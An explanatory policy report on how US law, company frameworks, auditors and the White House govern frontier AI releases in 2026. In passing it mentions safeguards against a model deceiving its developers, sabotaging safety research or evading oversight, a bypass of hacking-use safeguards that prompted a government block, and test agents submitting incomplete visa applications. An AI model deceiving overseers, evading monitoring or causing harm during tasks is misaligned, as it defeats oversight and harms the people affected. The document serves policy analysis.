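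The first known test of SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. It was a programming model and the first that OpenAI rated High for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke the law because OpenAI hadn't put in place safeguards required by its own *Preparedness Framework*. For models rated High for cyberattacks, the framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research.

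OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had found no such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nolan reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

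The Midas Project has the better argument on the burden of proof. It pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. In other cases, OpenAI has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that it had. With the same caution about autonomy, OpenAI would probably have needed the safeguards even under its own interpretation of the rule. The dispute over the rule's wording is harder to judge. OpenAI did at least publish its interpretation with the model, but a company that clarifies an unclear rule on launch day is in effect choosing the rule after seeing the test results.

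The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No fine, lawsuit or settlement seems to have become public since, and in September Not For Private Gain still described the violation only as something "some have claimed". Nobody outside the office yet knows whether a developer can avoid enforcement of SB 53 by calling its own policy ambiguous.

### OpenAI's second framework

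Three months after the complaint, OpenAI gave California a different document to enforce, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In a notice of 28 May, OpenAI (2026) said this document explains how its practices fit new legal requirements, while the *Preparedness Framework* covers practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI designates the new document as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU's Code.

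Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the *Preparedness Framework*. The two documents differ on several points that matter for a release.

| Subject | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the Critical level during development | OpenAI halts development until it has specified safeguards | No explicit duty to halt |
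| Outside testing | When OpenAI judges that a launch warrants it and good testers are available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who assesses thresholds and safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group, which advises leadership | No one named, though the group's advice informs the written justification |
| Internal use | Covered for some powerful models | Covered in some cases, for the risk that a model evades oversight |
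| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident |
| Large-scale manipulation of people | Not one of the three main dangers | Covered, but with no settled risk levels |

The critics are right about the duty to halt, which is the most important difference for a very dangerous model. Their point about outside testing is weaker, because the older framework also lets OpenAI decide when to arrange it. They also leave out that the new framework covers much smaller disasters and adds manipulation to the list of risks. Under the new framework's one firm rule on releases, OpenAI does not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But the framework gives no number for "acceptable", so a prosecutor would find the rule hard to use.

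The new framework also lacks the rule that the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint relied on. Under the new text, a High rating for cyberattacks doesn't trigger safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. If OpenAI released a similar model in the same way today, the Midas Project probably couldn't cite a broken promise under SB 53.

Keeping two documents has a decent defence. A company with only one might delete every promise it couldn't guarantee, and the public would no longer see its more ambitious aims. With two, journalists and employees can still hold OpenAI to the *Preparedness Framework*, even if the state can't. Still, one would expect the same arrangement from a company that wants to limit its legal exposure, and nothing in SB 53 prevents it. The attorneys general who approved OpenAI's restructuring have separate power over the company through their restructuring agreements, and a new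 framework can't reduce that power.

### What an auditor can check

Outsiders can't enforce a promise if they don't know whether the company kept it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with deep access to private information verify developers' safety and security claims. These auditors would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions, whereas most current outside assessments cover only public products and documents.

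The January 2026 proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, from AI Assurance Level 1 to Level 4. At Level 1, the industry's current best practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At Level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company. At Level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, Level 2 for the leading developers. They acknowledge that Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

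This difference in access matters for a release decision. Suppose Larch reports that its new model passed, with an estimated risk of 0.6 per cent against a limit of 1 per cent. A Level 1 auditor might repeat the hacking test, get the same score and find nothing wrong. A Level 2 auditor could discover from the computing records that Larch ran the test three times and failed twice. The policy's edit history might show that somebody raised the limit from 0.5 to 1 per cent after the first run. In a private interview, the head of safety might say that she refused to sign until the chief executive called her at home.

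The auditor could establish all of this without knowing how dangerous the model is. The same access would have helped in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, because an auditor could have questioned OpenAI's lawyers about their advice and read their emails.

Auditors are less useful for checking the estimate itself. They can check whether Larch followed its method and whether the method is respectable, but nobody can yet prove that the chance of a rare catastrophe is 0.6 per cent rather than 2 per cent. They also can't decide whether 1 per cent is acceptable. Until Level 4 is possible, a company that tries to deceive its auditors may succeed.

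Model audits also go out of date quickly, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds. The finding would lapse automatically when those conditions change.

Even a thorough audit doesn't stop a launch unless somebody acts on it. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the board and in some cases to regulators, and having governments require audits of the AI they buy. A developer that risked losing a $200 million government contract would take a bad report more seriously than one that risked only a critical newspaper article. Internal auditors can do some of the same checking more often, but they depend on the company for their jobs.

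### Who pays the auditor

An outside auditor can depend on the company too. The United States has only about five frontier developers, so each is a very large customer. If an auditor earns $12 million a year and $5 million of it comes from Larch, a harsh report could cost it more than two-fifths of its income. That gives the auditor a reason to soften its report even if Larch never threatens it.

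Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial ties, for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, like the one the United States set up for financial auditors after Enron collapsed. Many in the group work for organisations that assess AI models or might do so, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so their employers could gain from more demand for audits. However, these safeguards would also restrict those employers, and the argument for them doesn't depend on who makes it.

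Two California bills of 2025 dealt with AI auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have helped a developer defend itself in lawsuits over injuries. This would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but also a reason to prefer a lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill, as introduced, would have stopped a developer from releasing an uncertified model.

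Governments could avoid the payment problem by doing the assessments themselves. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that private assessors make sense when there are too many products for officials to handle, but that officials could handle five or so developers. Government testers could also use classified information about attackers. Governments would still have to recruit testers from the companies being tested, since few other people have the skills, and compete with those companies' salaries.

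### OpenAI's proposal for a federal law

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for a federal law. The companies agree on a lot, including published risk assessments, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers, but disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release.

OpenAI's plan would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Department of Commerce, before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to launch, and would publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could launch without penalty. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman also urged Congress in person that week to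 pay for more testing and reject mandatory approval.

Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, reviewed the plan line by line. Her main objection is that the evaluator can't block a release. Publishing a warning may embarrass the developer, and the plan preserves liability for severe harm, but a lawsuit would come only after the harm, such as an epidemic, had happened. She also criticises the deadline, because it weakens the rule most when CAISI is busiest. If CAISI can test two models a month and five developers each submit one in the same month, with a one-month deadline, three of the five could legally be released untested.

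The plan would also cancel state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI had working tests, SB 53 would be gone before its replacement worked. Several of the tests don't exist, and the plan never defines "severe risk", a term much of it depends on.

The best argument for OpenAI's design is that no official could hold up a product for political reasons. Advice can also be effective, as it was in Pfizer's drug trial. But Pfizer would have needed a regulator's approval later, while a developer under OpenAI's plan never needs anyone's.

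### Anthropic's proposal for a federal law

Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, would give a government agency power over releases. Its plan covers companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Each would hire an independent evaluator to review its risk reports and publish any disagreements. As one option for Congress, the agency could act if:

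- the company hadn't published the required reports or evaluation
- the evaluator wasn't qualified or independent enough
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

The agency could then fine the company, bar it from deploying further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use. To limit abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court first and forbid it from acting on its own view of the risk. Anthropic supported the state transparency laws but no longer thinks transparency is enough, according to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

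Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to protect its own position and of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The revenue and spending limits partly answer the first accusation because they would exempt small companies. But a company that grew past the limits would face the full cost of compliance at once, while Anthropic already does much of what it proposes.

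The plan's details are also weaker than its headline suggests. Most of the agency's powers apply to models that are already on sale or to a company's next model, so a dangerous model could reach the public before anyone intervened. If the agency isn't allowed to use its own judgement, it can act on the danger itself only when the developer or the evaluator has admitted that the risk is significant. Anthropic suggests rating evaluators and assigning them at random in high-stakes cases, which would help a lot. Otherwise, a developer could choose and pay the one outsider whose opinion might stop its launch.

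Anthropic's plan is still the stronger of the two for catastrophic risks, because someone other than the developer could say no to a release. It would be even stronger if the evaluator had to report before the launch.

### The government blocks a model

When Anthropic published its plan, the US government could already stop a model by other means. Two days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

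The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the U.S. order to suspend access to Fable 5 as the first known order of its kind under export-control powers. According to Anthropic, the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited the model's use for certain hacking tasks. The company called the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written evidence. Defense Mirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law.

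The government lifted the controls about two weeks later. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Nobody published a test that the model had failed in June or passed by July. The order was enforceable, but other developers can't tell from it which test result would get their own models blocked. Since the government can already block models, the case seems to be a better argument for written criteria and a right of appeal than for denying officials more power, though people who fear political interference can cite it for that too.

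### The White House accord

The Trump administration has otherwise relied on voluntary measures. In June it issued an executive order asking developers to submit models for government testing up to 30 days before full release. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI).

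Each company promised four kinds of control:

- internal monitoring of its models during training and use
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

Trump called the AI Responsibility Accord "morally binding", but Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't name the auditors or establish a common way of testing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this "self-policing" with the government scrutiny that the June order set up.

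None of the four promises concerns the decision to release. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as the company intends, so a developer with undemanding controls could get a good report. If the auditor found a serious fault the day before a launch, the company could keep its promise to fix the fault and still launch on schedule.

Two months after the accord, officials and the signatories were still setting deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same January date. The December deadline suggests that some signatories had not yet hired an auditor.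 CNA mentions no consequence for missing a date.

The accord may lead to binding rules. It states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Jay Clayton, who heads the president's new Super Intelligence Force, said in October that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat". His task force is considering whether to make developers report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). As an example of an incident, he cited Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. The task force's recommendations are due around 1 February 2027. If reports were mandatory, the government would learn sooner when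 a model had done harm, but the reports would not give anyone the power to stop the next release.
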